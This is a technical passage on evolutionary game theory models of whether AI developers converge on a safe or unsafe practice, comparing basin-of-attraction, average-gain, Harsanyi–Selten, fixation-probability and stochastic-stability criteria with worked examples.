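For n developers, the test weights each gain d_k by C(n − 1, k), and Safe passes if the weighted sum is positive. With four or more developers, there may be several tipping points. The sign of w(1/2) then shows only which way a population moves from an even split.

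On a graph of w against x, the sizes of the basins are the widths of the intervals where w is negative and where it is positive, whereas the average-gain test compares the areas between the curve and the axis. An action with a narrow basin can therefore pass the test if its payoff advantage there is large enough.

For a large population, the potential becomes W(x), the area under w from 0 to x, with area below the axis counted as negative. W falls until the tipping point x* and then rises, so it has a minimum at x* and a local maximum at each end. Under the replicator equation, the population moves to the maximum on the side of x* where it starts, while the average-gain test selects the higher maximum.

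### The tests are nested

Bukowski and Miękisz compare the basin test with the Harsanyi–Selten test, for which they use Kim's condition a³ > 2abc + c³. They prove that if b is positive and Safe has the larger basin, Safe is also risk-dominant in Harsanyi and Selten's sense. The proof starts from the basin test in the form a − c > 2b and multiplies both sides by a² + ac + c², which gives a³ − c³ > 2b(a² + ac + c²). Because b is positive, the right side is larger than 2abc, so a³ > 2abc + c³.

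The last step drops 2ba² and 2bc², so a game can pass the Harsanyi–Selten test and fail the basin test. The example from Bukowski and Miękisz, with a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3, does this. Safe passes the first test because a³ is 64 and 2abc + c³ is 51, but fails the second because a is 4 and 2b + c is 5. The tipping point is about 0.535, so all-Unsafe attracts about 53.5% of the starting shares and all-Safe about 46.5%.

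Safe and Unsafe tie exactly on average gain in this example, because a and b + c are both 4. The valley in W is about 0.88 deep from either end. Unsafe has the wider basin, but Safe's larger advantage within its own basin exactly offsets this. The example therefore separates basin size from risk dominance only in Harsanyi and Selten's sense. Raising a slightly above 4 is enough to separate basin size from what papers on AI races call risk dominance.

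For positive b, the three tests form a sequence in which passing one guarantees passing the next. Writing each test as an upper limit on b shows this.

| Test | Safe passes if b is below |
|---|---|
| Basin | (a − c)/2 |
| Average-gain | a − c |
| Harsanyi–Selten | (a − c)(a² + ac + c²)/(2ac) |

If a is no greater than c, none of the limits is above zero and Safe fails every test. If a is greater than c, the average-gain limit is twice the basin limit, and the Harsanyi–Selten limit is higher still because a² + c² is at least 2ac. So Safe passes the average-gain test whenever it has the larger basin, and it passes the Harsanyi–Selten test whenever it passes the average-gain test.

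With b = 1 and c = 3, as in the published example, Safe passes the Harsanyi–Selten test once a is above about 3.66, the average-gain test once a is above 4, and the basin test once a is above 5.

| a | Tipping point | Harsanyi–Selten | Average-gain | Basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.556 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 3.8 | 0.543 | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 4 | 0.535 | Safe | tie | Unsafe |
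| 4.5 | 0.517 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 5 | 0.500 | Safe | Safe | tie |
| 5.5 | 0.485 | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The tipping point moves by only about 0.07 across the whole table. The tests give opposite results in the middle rows, but the basins there are nearly equal in size, and the disagreement affects few starting shares.

When b is negative, so that one Safe partner is enough to make the practice worthwhile, the order reverses. Exchanging the names of the two actions turns a, b and c into c, −b and a, so everything proved about Safe for positive b applies to Unsafe. The published example with the names exchanged has a = 3, b = −1 and c = 4. Safe then has the larger basin, at 53.5%, so copying favours it even though Unsafe is risk-dominant in Harsanyi and Selten's sense.

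### How small the basin of a risk-dominant outcome can be

The tests disagree more when b is larger. With a = 4, b = 4 and c = 1, a³ is again 64 and 2abc + c³ is 33, so Safe is comfortably risk-dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's definition. But it fails the average-gain test, since b + c is 5, which is greater than a, and its basin is only 32%.

This basin can be arbitrarily small. As c approaches zero, the tipping point approaches 2b/(a + 2b), so Safe's basin approaches a/(a + 2b). Safe also passes the Harsanyi–Selten test for any positive a, provided that c is small enough. Choosing a small a and then a much smaller c therefore makes the basin tiny while keeping Safe risk-dominant. In each of the following games, b = 4 and Safe is risk-dominant in Harsanyi and Selten's sense.

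| a | c | Observer's predicted share of Safe | Tipping point | Safe's basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.679 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.889 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 1.2% |

The third column shows how this happens. Harsanyi and Selten's test depends on the sign of w at the observer's prediction, so it gives the same answer as running the replicator equation from a starting share of a/(a + c). The basin test is equivalent to starting from one half. When c is a tiny fraction of a, the observer predicts almost universal adoption, a share high enough to exceed even a tipping point of 0.988.

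The games in the lower rows are unusual because a developer's choice hardly affects its payoff when its two rivals agree, but being Unsafe is worth a great deal when they disagree. The lopsided prediction makes disagreement unlikely, so the large payoff b has little effect. In a population with a wide mixture of Safe and Unsafe players, that payoff would arise often, and the share of Safe players would fall almost everywhere.

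The average-gain test does not allow such extremes with three developers. At a share of 2/3, the gain function is

w(2/3) = (4a − 4b − c)/9.

If a is greater than b + c, then 4a − 4b − c is greater than 3c, which is positive, so the tipping point is below 2/3. The basin of an outcome with the higher average gain therefore covers more than a third of the starting shares. An outcome that is risk-dominant in the sense used by the AI-race papers can have the smaller basin, but not a negligible one.

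### The stag hunt in larger groups

In the stag hunt where Safe pays off only if all n developers choose it, w(x) = x^(n−1) − h, and the three tests become upper limits on h, the payoff from Unsafe. Safe passes the basin test if h is below 1/2^(n−1), the probability that n − 1 developers all choose Safe when each tosses a fair coin. It passes the average-gain test if h is below 1/n, the average of x^(n−1) over x from 0 to 1. It passes the Harsanyi–Selten test if h is below the solution of (1 − h)^(n−1) = h.

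| n | Basin limit | Average-gain limit | Harsanyi–Selten limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.382 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.200 | 0.276 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.176 |

With three developers, the payoff from all-Safe must be four times the payoff from Unsafe for all-Safe to have the larger basin, three times for it to have the higher average gain, and about 2.6 times for it to pass the Harsanyi–Selten test. With ten developers, the multiples are 512, 10 and about 5.7. The multiple for the larger basin doubles with each additional developer.

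As h rises, all-Safe's basin shrinks more gradually than the basin limit suggests. With ten developers and h = 0.01, which is five times the basin limit, the tipping point is about 0.60, so all-Safe still attracts 40% of the starting shares. The basin test shows only which basin is larger. At h = 0.15, Safe passes only the Harsanyi–Selten test, and its basin is down to 19%.

In this game, too, a winner's basin can become very small, though that takes more developers. At the Harsanyi–Selten limit, the tipping point is 1 − h, so Safe's basin has size h, which is 38% with three developers, 28% with five and 18% with ten. At the average-gain limit, it is 42%, 33% and 23%. Both basins shrink towards zero as the group grows, so the average-gain test guarantees a basin of more than a third only with three developers.

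### What the size of a basin means

A basin of 46.5% means a 46.5% chance of ending there only if every starting share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Hirota makes this assumption when measuring a basin as the fraction of starting states that reach an equilibrium, but uses a separate test to determine where a particular starting state ends up.

Even with the same payoffs and copying rule, a different assumption about developers' first choices can greatly change the answer. Suppose each developer in Bukowski and Miękisz's example makes its first choice by tossing a coin. With 100 developers, the chance that the share of Safe players starts above 0.535 is about 24%. With 1,000 developers, it is about 1%, because the starting share is almost certain to be close to one half.

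Equal weighting is still useful for summarising a game when nobody knows where play begins. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) uses the sizes of the regions of attraction to calculate how well the replicator equation performs on average, and treats these sizes as a quantitative form of risk dominance in the two-player stag hunt. The same calculation for the three-developer stag hunt with h = 1/2 gives all-Safe a weight of 0.29 and all-Unsafe 0.71. The expected final payoff is about 0.65, compared with 1 if everyone were Safe.

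In *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, Zhang and Hofbauer (2015) distinguish two ways to select an equilibrium with the replicator equation. The first selects the equilibrium with the largest basin, and the second selects the one that the population reaches from the centre of the range of starting states. In a single population with two actions and one tipping point, the centre is an even split, so both rules always select the same equilibrium. When the two players have different roles, the starting state is a pair of shares, one for each role, and the rules may select different equilibria.

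An actual industry starts at a particular share of adopters, which is usually zero or low for a new safety practice, and copying spreads the practice only if that share exceeds the tipping point. In the three-developer stag hunt with h = 0.2, Safe passes all three tests and has a basin of 55%, but the tipping point is about 0.45. If 10% of developers adopt the practice at first, copying will eliminate it. If the starting share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and one half, the chance of ending all-Safe is about 11%.

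An established practice can persist even if its basin is small. With h = 0.7, Safe fails all three tests and its basin is only 16%. Yet if 90% of developers already follow the practice, a Safe developer has two Safe partners 81% of the time, which is worth more than 0.7, so adoption spreads to the rest. Golman and Page point out that an equilibrium can be stable even when its basin is arbitrarily small. A small basin means that the practice would survive only minor lapses, but it is no reason to expect a lapse.

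Someone trying to change an industry's practice therefore learns more by treating the tipping point as a distance than as a probability. Starting from all-Unsafe, x* is the share of developers that must adopt Safe together before imitation spreads it further. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3, that share is just over half of the industry. In the last row of the b = 4 table, it is nearly 99%, even though Harsanyi and Selten's test selects Safe in both games.

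Experimental economists also use "basin of attraction" for a range of beliefs. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), the basin of the strategy "always defect" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the set of beliefs about the other player for which that strategy has the higher expected payoff. With one opponent, the same calculation gives the cutoff for beliefs and the cutoff for population shares, but a belief is one player's estimate of what the other will do, while a starting share is the fraction of the population already using a strategy.

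The size of a basin depends on how players can respond as well as on the payoffs. *Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium* (Miękisz and Płatkowski, 2018) models individuals who can move between two habitats and settle wherever their current strategy earns more. With the paper's example payoffs, the efficient strategy needs a share above 60% to spread by the replicator equation alone. Suppose its share is 50% in one habitat and 20% in the other, and individuals reproduce at the same pace in both. Without migration, the efficient strategy dies out in both habitats. The paper's theorem implies that if migration responds to payoff differences more than ten times as strongly as reproduction does, the efficient strategy takes over the first habitat and almost the whole population ends up there. If safe developers could seek each other out in a similar way, for example by forming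 a consortium, they might succeed from a starting share that would be too small if they met other developers at random.

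## Imitation with chance in a finite population

Under the replicator equation, a population that starts below the tipping point always ends all-Unsafe. A real industry has a limited number of developers, and one occasionally copies a rival that is doing worse. A run of such errors can carry the population across the tipping point in either direction. The long-run outcome then depends on how hard each equilibrium is to leave. In the most widely used model of imitation, the average-gain test determines which equilibrium is harder to leave, and the action with the smaller basin can prevail.

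### Pairwise comparison

Take a population of N developers, many more than the n that play any one game. At each step, a randomly chosen developer compares its payoff with that of another randomly chosen developer. It copies the other's action with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the other's payoff minus its own. Each payoff is an average over all the groups a developer could join, so luck in a single game plays no part. Arne Traulsen, Martin Nowak and Jorge Pacheco introduced this process in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006). They took the formula, known as the Fermi function, from statistical physics, where β is the inverse of temperature.

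In the imitation model, β is the strength of selection, or how closely copying follows payoffs. At β = 0, a developer copies with probability 1/2 whatever the payoffs. If the other developer earns 3 more, the probability is 57% at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 1. When β is very large, developers copy anyone who earns more and almost never copy anyone who earns less. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only for a given unit of payoff.

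*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which applies this rule to cooperation on AI safety, equates very large β with best response. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, describe the same limit as imitation. Imitation is the better description, because under this rule a developer cannot switch to an action that nobody uses any more.

As N grows, the errors average out. The share of Safe players then changes at the rate x(1 − x)tanh(βw(x)/2), which has the same sign as w(x), so the tipping point and basins are the same as in the replicator equation. With finite N, the process continues until one action has disappeared. The fixation probability of Safe, ρ_S, is the chance that a population with one Safe developer and N − 1 Unsafe ones eventually becomes all Safe. ρ_U is the corresponding probability for a lone Unsafe developer.

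### Which action takes over more easily

Write Δ(j) for Safe's average payoff minus Unsafe's when j developers are Safe. The number of Safe developers rises by one if an Unsafe developer looks at a Safe one and copies it, and falls by one if the reverse happens. Both kinds of meeting are equally likely, so only the copying probabilities differ:

chance of a fall / chance of a rise = exp(−βΔ(j)).

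Now let P(j) be the probability that a population with j Safe developers ends all-Safe. This probability must equal its own average after the next step. A possible rise and a possible fall therefore balance:

chance of a rise × [P(j + 1) − P(j)] = chance of a fall × [P(j) − P(j − 1)].

Each increment in P is thus exp(−βΔ(j)) times the one before. The first increment, P(1) − P(0), is ρ_S, because P(0) is zero. The last is 1 − P(N − 1), which is the chance that a lone Unsafe developer takes over, or ρ_U. Multiplying the factors from the first increment to the last gives

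ρ_S/ρ_U = exp(β × [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1)]).

Traulsen and Hauert derive this ratio for two-player games, and no step depends on the size of the group.

The sum runs over every mixed state and includes the size of each payoff difference as well as its sign. To leave an equilibrium, the population has to pass through states where the new action earns less, so developers must repeatedly copy someone who is doing worse, which is less likely the larger the loss. A long stretch of small losses can therefore be easier to cross than a short stretch of large ones, whereas the replicator equation's basins depend only on the length of the stretch.

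For large N, the sum is approximately N times the average of w. With three developers, the sum is approximately N(a − b − c)/3, so Safe has the higher fixation probability if a > b + c.

Traulsen and Hauert define the risk-dominant action as the one with the larger basin, and they find that it also has the higher fixation probability. Both statements are correct for two players, but with three players, the action with the larger basin may have the lower fixation probability.

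### A correction for small populations

Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, give the exact condition for any N. In a three-developer game, it amounts to

Δ(1) + … + Δ(N − 1) = N(a − b − c)/3 − (payoff in all-Safe − payoff in all-Unsafe).

The last term arises because a developer is never its own partner. When j developers are Safe, an Unsafe developer has j possible Safe partners, but a Safe developer has only j − 1. This hurts Safe if Safe partners are valuable. The correction therefore works against the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

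In the earlier game with a = 4.5, b = 1 and c = 3, Safe passes the average-gain test but has the smaller basin, at 48%. Suppose Unsafe always earns 3, and Safe earns 0, 2 or 7.5 with zero, one or two Safe partners. With N = 50, the sum is 50 × 0.5/3 − 4.5, or about 3.83. This is positive, so Safe has the higher fixation probability, but the correction of 4.5 removes more than half of its advantage. At N = 27 the sum is zero, and in smaller populations Unsafe has the higher fixation probability.

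For the stag hunt that needs all n developers, the corrected condition is

h < (N − n)/(n(N − 1)).

With groups of three, the limit on h is 0.333 in a very large population, 0.320 with 50 developers and 0.259 with ten. The limit reaches zero when N equals n, but that case, in which all developers play in the same group, needs separate treatment.

### Larger groups and other processes

When players interact in groups of n in a large population, Safe has the higher fixation probability if the sum of its payoffs over every possible number of Safe partners, from 0 to n − 1, exceeds the same sum for Unsafe. This is the same condition as the average-gain test. Gokhale and Traulsen credit the rule to Kurokawa and Ihara's *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games* (2009).

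Kurokawa and Ihara respond to the argument that reciprocity cannot explain cooperation in large groups because the basin of the cooperative equilibrium shrinks rapidly as groups grow. Fixation probabilities give a less pessimistic result. In the stag hunt that requires everyone to play Safe, all-Safe has the larger basin only if h is below a limit that halves with each extra developer. In a large finite population, all-Safe has the higher fixation probability only if h is below a limit that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/n.

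Gokhale and Traulsen obtain the rule from the Moran process, a model of reproduction from population genetics. At each step, one individual produces an identical copy, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen individual. In an industry, the equivalent would be a successful practice spreading to a developer picked at random. Fitness depends on payoff, and there are two common ways to define it:

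| Process | Chance of a fall / chance of a rise | When the sum rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison with the Fermi function | exp(−βΔ) | Any β |
| Moran, fitness = exp(β × payoff) | exp(−βΔ) | Any β |
| Moran, fitness = 1 − β + β × payoff | about 1 − βΔ when β is small | Weak selection |

The first two processes have identical fixation probabilities because fixation probabilities depend only on the ratio in the second column. Under weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, the rule holds for any process that changes one player at a time and has a ratio approximately linear in the payoff difference. Gokhale and Traulsen note that some other ways of turning payoff into fitness give slightly different results when selection is stronger.

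The form of the copying rule can restore the basin test. Suppose a developer sees only which action earns more on average, and when it meets someone using the other action, it moves to the better action with probability 0.9 and to the worse one with probability 0.1. Each state in which Safe is ahead then multiplies ρ_S/ρ_U by 9, and each state in which it is behind divides the ratio by 9, however large the payoff difference. In the example with 50 developers, Unsafe is ahead in 26 mixed states and Safe in 23, so Unsafe's fixation probability is 9³, or 729, times as high as Safe's. For the average-gain test to be decisive, copying must therefore involve more than chance, because developers must also be less likely to switch to the worse action when the payoff difference is larger.

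### Doing better than a neutral newcomer

Safe can be more likely to replace Unsafe than Unsafe is to replace Safe, and still be unlikely to spread. Its chance of spreading can therefore also be compared with that of a neutral newcomer, whose action earns the same payoff as everyone else's. By symmetry, each of the N developers' actions is then equally likely to take over eventually, so a neutral newcomer's action takes over with probability 1/N.

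Adding up the increments in P gives the exact fixation probability:

1/ρ_S = 1 + Σ exp(−β[Δ(1) + … + Δ(k)]), summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

When β is small, exp(−y) is approximately 1 − y, and the right side becomes N − βΣ(N − j)Δ(j). A lone adopter's chance of taking over the population therefore exceeds the neutral value, 1/N, if Σ(N − j)Δ(j) is positive. In a large population, this requires the integral of (1 − x)w(x) from 0 to 1 to be positive. The factor 1 − x gives most weight to states with few Safe developers, which Safe must pass through to spread from one developer to all.

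With two players, w(x) = gx − l(1 − x) and the integral is g/6 − l/3. The condition is then g > 2l, or equivalently a tipping point below 1/3, which is known as the one-third law. Traulsen and Hauert explain the law by noting that an invading player has, on average, one third of its interactions with its own type and two thirds with the other.

For three players, the integrals of (1 − x)x², 2x(1 − x)² and (1 − x)³ are 1/12, 1/6 and 1/4. The condition is a/12 − b/6 − c/4 > 0, or

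a > 2b + 3c.

Gokhale and Traulsen's general version multiplies each gain d_k by n − k and sums the results, which gives the same weights of 3, 2 and 1. They point out that with more than two players, the condition no longer corresponds to a tipping point at a fixed position.

The condition a > 2b + 3c is much harder for Safe to meet than a > b + c. In the example, a is 4.5 and 2b + 3c is 11, so a lone Safe adopter does worse than neutral. A lone Unsafe developer in a Safe industry does better than neutral only if c > 3a − 2b. Here c is 3 and 3a − 2b is 11.5, so it also does worse than neutral. In a three-developer coordination game the two conditions cannot both hold, since adding them gives a + c > 3(a + c). Often neither holds, and both equilibria then resist newcomers.

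The one-third law holds for many kinds of copying. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) derives it for pairwise comparison with a general imitation function, when a first-order approximation in the strength of selection is adequate. *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) extends the n-player condition to all processes in the domain of Kingman's coalescent, roughly those in which no single player's action spreads to a large part of the population in one step.

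But the law requires very weak selection. Traulsen and Hauert find that it applies when Nβ is far below 1. In a coordination game, a first adopter always starts at a disadvantage, so when Nβ is far above 1, its action has almost no chance of taking over, as the replicator equation predicts.

### Long-run shares

If developers only copied one another, the process would end at fixation. Suppose instead that a developer occasionally tries the other action without copying anyone, perhaps because new managers want to test a practice that no rival uses. If such experiments are rare enough, each one either dies out or spreads to the whole industry before the next begins. The population is then almost always all-Safe or all-Unsafe, so it is enough to track the moves between these two states. Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof justified this approximation in *Imitation processes with small mutations* (2006).

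From all-Unsafe, the chance that an experiment leads to all-Safe is ρ_S. From all-Safe, the chance that one leads to all-Unsafe is ρ_U. In the long run, moves in the two directions must be equally frequent. If experiments are equally common in both states, then

long-run share of time in all-Safe = ρ_S/(ρ_S + ρ_U).

This is above one half whenever the sum of payoff differences is positive. A large population of imitators therefore spends most of its time at the equilibrium that passes the average-gain test, even if that equilibrium has the smaller basin.

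Models of AI races rely on this calculation. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) describes its use for 100 development teams, with one state for each strategy that all the teams might share. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses pairwise comparison with β = 0.1 for most of its results. It defines risk dominance by comparing fixation probabilities, so the term there already refers to the outcome of a particular imitation process.

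The example with a = 4.5, b = 1, c = 3 and N = 50 gives these results:

| β | ρ_S | ρ_U | Long-run share of all-Safe | Chance of reaching all-Safe from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 69 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2,300 | 59% | 45% |
| 1 | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 3 × 10²¹ | 98% | 29% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions as selection gets stronger. An evenly split population starts just below the tipping point, so stronger selection makes it more likely to reach all-Unsafe first. But stronger selection also makes all-Safe more common in the long run, because all-Safe is the harder equilibrium to leave.

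This long-run share holds only if experiments are equally common in both directions. If developers in a Safe industry try Unsafe k times as often as developers in an Unsafe industry try Safe, the odds of all-Safe fall by a factor of k. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 1.5 to 1, so Unsafe would have the larger share if experiments with it were more than about 1.5 times as common. Deadlines and investors could easily have that effect. At β = 1, experiments with Unsafe would need to be 46 times as common.

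Experiments must also be rare relative to the length of a takeover. According to Gokhale and Traulsen's 2014 review, a neutral newcomer that takes over in a Moran process needs N(N − 1) steps on average. For 50 developers, that is 2,450 steps, or 49 for each developer. If every developer reconsidered its practices once a month, a takeover would last about four years. If experiments are more frequent than that, they can overlap, and the population is often mixed. Gokhale and Traulsen then measure success by an action's average share of the population. A closed formula exists for three-player games under weak selection but not for groups of every size.

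*Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* shows that a successful takeover by a single player takes the same time on average, whichever action that player uses. The long-run shares differ only because more attempts fail in one direction than in the other.

### How long an escape takes

The long-run share can be irrelevant to an industry that has only a few decades to settle on a practice. To leave an equilibrium, the population must pass through every state up to the tipping point while payoffs favor moving back. A larger population has more such states, so the expected number of failed attempts grows exponentially with N. Until an attempt succeeds, the starting point determines the outcome.

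In the example, Safe's losses between all-Unsafe and the tipping point add up to 43.7, which is the height of the barrier out of all-Unsafe. The barrier out of all-Safe is 47.6, and the difference, 3.83, determines the long-run shares. The most difficult state to reach is less accessible by a factor of exp(43.7β), which is about 79 at β = 0.1 and 10¹⁹ at β = 1. The fixation probability is lower still because several states near the tipping point are almost as hard to pass.

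At β = 0.1, an industry that starts all-Unsafe needs about 1,600 experiments on average before Safe takes over, or about 1,600 years at one experiment a year. At one a week it would take about 31 years, but such frequent experiments would overlap and the approximation would fail. At β = 1, the expected number of experiments is 6 × 10¹⁹, so no industry will last long enough for the 98% share to apply.

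Doubling the population to 100 developers at β = 0.1 raises all-Safe's long-run share from 59% to 77%, but it also raises the expected number of experiments needed to leave all-Unsafe from 1,600 to about 160,000. For large N, this number grows roughly in proportion to exp(0.855βN), where 0.855 is the area between w and the axis below the tipping point. The log-odds of all-Safe grow by only 0.167β per additional developer. So in this game, a high long-run share for all-Safe always comes with a much longer wait to leave all-Unsafe.

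Traulsen and Hauert illustrate the effect of the starting point with a two-player coordination game in a population of 50, where the tipping point is at 37.5 players. Without selection, an action's chance of taking over rises linearly with the number of players who start with it. As selection strengthens, the line bends into a step at the tipping point. The three-developer example is similar. At β = 1, a population of 50 ends all-Safe less than 1% of the time if it starts with 20 Safe developers, and 93% of the time if it starts with 30. The basins are a good guide to the first outcome the industry reaches unless copying is very noisy or the population starts near the tipping point.

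The wait varies among games where the tests disagree. In the three-developer stag hunt with h = 0.26, the tipping point is 0.51, so slightly less than half of the starting shares again lead to all-Safe. With N = 50 and β = 1, all-Safe has a long-run share of 95%, and Safe needs about 1,700 experiments to take over from all-Unsafe. In the main example, a 95% share would require β ≈ 0.77, and the wait would exceed 10¹⁵ experiments. The stag hunt has a low barrier compared with its average gain, whereas the main example has two high barriers of nearly equal height.

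Chance can therefore overturn the prediction from basin size within a realistic period only if the barrier is low. Small populations, noisy copying and small losses for early adopters all make this more likely, although in a small population the correction for self-exclusion also puts Safe at a disadvantage. In a large industry where developers follow payoffs closely, the average-gain test ranks the two equilibria by how long each would last, and the industry may never leave the first one it reaches. Stochastic stability takes this reasoning to the limit by identifying which outcome remains as the rate of random mistakes approaches zero.

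## Random mistakes under best response and imitation

Suppose developers usually follow their revision rule but occasionally choose the other action by mistake. Any state can then lead to any other, so each state's long-run frequency does not depend on where the population started. An outcome is stochastically stable if its long-run frequency does not approach zero as the probability of a mistake does. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the concept in 1990. Stochastic stability usually selects one equilibrium, but which one depends on the kind of mistakes developers make and how much they know about payoffs.

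### Counting mistakes

If leaving an equilibrium takes m mistakes, each with probability ε, the chance of leaving is roughly proportional to ε^m. When ε is tiny, each additional mistake required makes leaving far less likely. So if all-Safe and all-Unsafe are the only states where the population can settle, the one that takes more mistakes to leave is stochastically stable.

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob used this reasoning in 1993 for a population playing two-player games. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* describes their model as one in which payoffs are averages over all possible opponents, the action with the higher payoff gains players in each period, and every player has the same small chance of switching by mistake. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable in a large enough population.

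The argument also applies to groups of n. Moving the population from all-Unsafe to the tipping point takes about x*N mistakes, and moving it there from all-Safe takes about (1 − x*)N. Safe is therefore stochastically stable if x* is below one half, which is the same condition as the basin test. This holds whether developers copy the action with the higher payoff or work out their best response, since the model requires only that the action with the higher payoff gain players.

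Kim's analysis of n-player games confirms this. *Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games with Multiple Populations* (Maruta and Okada, 2009) writes out the calculation for a single population whose members meet at random. The number of mistaken players needed to escape all-Unsafe is the smallest y at which w(y/N) is no longer negative, which is again the tipping point.

In the earlier game with a = 4.5, b = 1 and c = 3, Unsafe again always earns 3, and Safe earns 0, 2 or 7.5 with zero, one or two Safe partners. Safe passes the average-gain test but has a tipping point of about 0.517. If 100 developers all revise in every period, it takes 53 simultaneous mistakes to leave all-Unsafe and 48 to leave all-Safe. When the probability of a mistake is ε = 0.01, this difference of five mistakes makes all-Unsafe about ten billion times as common as all-Safe in the long run.

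### When costly mistakes are rarer

Kandori, Mailath and Rob's developers are as likely to make an expensive mistake as a cheap one. Lawrence Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993) is an early source for the alternative assumption that players make a mistake less often if it costs them more. In the log-linear rule, a developer revising its choice picks Safe with probability

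1/(1 + exp(−β × gain from Safe)),

where the gain is Safe's payoff minus Unsafe's against what the other developers are currently doing. Pairwise comparison uses the same formula, but here a developer compares its own two options and can choose one that nobody else uses.

In the example with β = 1, a developer in an all-Unsafe industry loses 3 by switching to Safe and switches in about 4.7% of revisions. A developer in an all-Safe industry loses 4.5 by switching to Unsafe and switches in about 1.1%. The first steps away from all-Safe are therefore less likely than the first steps away from all-Unsafe, which can compensate for all-Safe's smaller basin.

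To find which equilibrium prevails, let D(j) be the gain from Safe for a developer when j of the other N − 1 developers are Safe, and suppose one randomly chosen developer revises at a time. The number of Safe developers rises from j to j + 1 when the process picks one of the N − j Unsafe developers and that developer chooses Safe. The reverse happens when the process picks one of the j + 1 Safe developers and that developer chooses Unsafe. Both developers face j Safe others, so their gain from Safe is the same. In the long run, moves between neighbouring states must balance, which gives

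frequency of j + 1 / frequency of j = [(N − j)/(j + 1)] × exp(βD(j)).

Multiplying these ratios from j = 0 to N − 1 cancels the fractions. For three-developer games, the gains D(0) to D(N − 1) add up to exactly N(a − b − c)/3, so

frequency of all-Safe / frequency of all-Unsafe = exp(βN(a − b − c)/3).

As β grows and mistakes disappear, the action that passes the average-gain test is the stochastically stable one. The formula needs no correction for small populations, unlike the result for pairwise comparison. With 50 developers and β = 1, the odds of all-Safe against all-Unsafe are about 4,160 to 1, compared with 46 to 1 under pairwise comparison.

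This agrees with the role of the potential function in *Long-run behavior of games with many players*, which covers two-player games between neighbours on a grid. The long-run frequency of each configuration there is proportional to the exponential of its potential divided by the noise level. The risk-dominant action has the higher potential, so everyone plays it as the noise disappears.

Both models of mistakes approach ordinary best response as the noise vanishes, but they select opposite outcomes in the example. Which outcome is stochastically stable therefore depends on how the mistakes disappear. Maruta and Okada cite James Bergin and Barton Lipman's *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996) among the works that study this dependence.

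In the 100-developer example, a small change in the probabilities of mistakes changes which equilibrium is stochastically stable. Suppose a mistake towards Unsafe still has probability ε, but a mistake towards Safe has probability ε^0.9. The 53 mistakes that lead out of all-Unsafe are then as likely as 47.7 mistakes of probability ε, fewer than the 48 that lead out of all-Safe, so Safe becomes stochastically stable. With ε = 0.01, a mistake towards Safe has a probability of about 1.6%, compared with 1% for a mistake towards Unsafe. A suitable exponent can make either equilibrium stochastically stable in any game of this kind.

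A constant ratio between the two mistake rates has no effect in the limit as ε approaches zero, but it can have a huge effect when ε is larger. If mistakes towards Safe are twice as likely, the chance of leaving all-Unsafe rises by a factor of about 2^53. At ε = 0.01, this makes all-Safe hundreds of thousands of times as common as all-Unsafe. All-Unsafe becomes more common only if ε is below about 0.0007. Stochastic stability may therefore be a poor guide to an industry in which companies depart from their usual practice several times in a hundred.

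### Payoffs from a single matching

So far, developers have compared payoffs averaged over every group they could join. In 1996, Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo instead assumed that everyone plays one game per period with randomly chosen partners. The action with the higher average payoff in those games then gains players, so luck in the matching affects what developers copy.

In a two-player game, random matching can help the payoff-dominant action spread. If two developers in an all-Unsafe population switch to Safe by mistake, they may be matched with each other. They then earn the all-Safe payoff, which is higher than what the Unsafe developers earn, and others start copying them. With further lucky matchings, Safe can spread through the whole population. Two mistakes cannot spread Unsafe through a large all-Safe population, because most Safe developers still meet each other and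 earn the highest payoff. The number of mistakes required to leave all-Safe grows with the population. Robson and Vega-Redondo therefore find that the payoff-dominant action is stochastically stable in a large population, even if the other action is risk-dominant.

Kamiński and colleagues extend the model to three-player games, where the population divides into groups of three each period. Their conditions depend on payoff levels as well as on a, b and c. Let s₂, s₁ and s₀ be Safe's payoffs with two, one or no Safe partners, and let u₂, u₁ and u₀ be Unsafe's corresponding payoffs. If both unanimous outcomes are strict equilibria and all-Safe is payoff-dominant (s₂ > u₀), their theorems for large populations are as follows.

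| Further condition | Mistakes to leave all-Unsafe | Mistakes to leave all-Safe | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₂ > u₁ | Bounded as N grows | Increases with N | All-Safe |
| s₂ < u₁ and s₁ < u₀ | 3 | 2 | All-Unsafe |
| s₂ < u₁ and s₁ > u₀ | 2 | 2 | Both |

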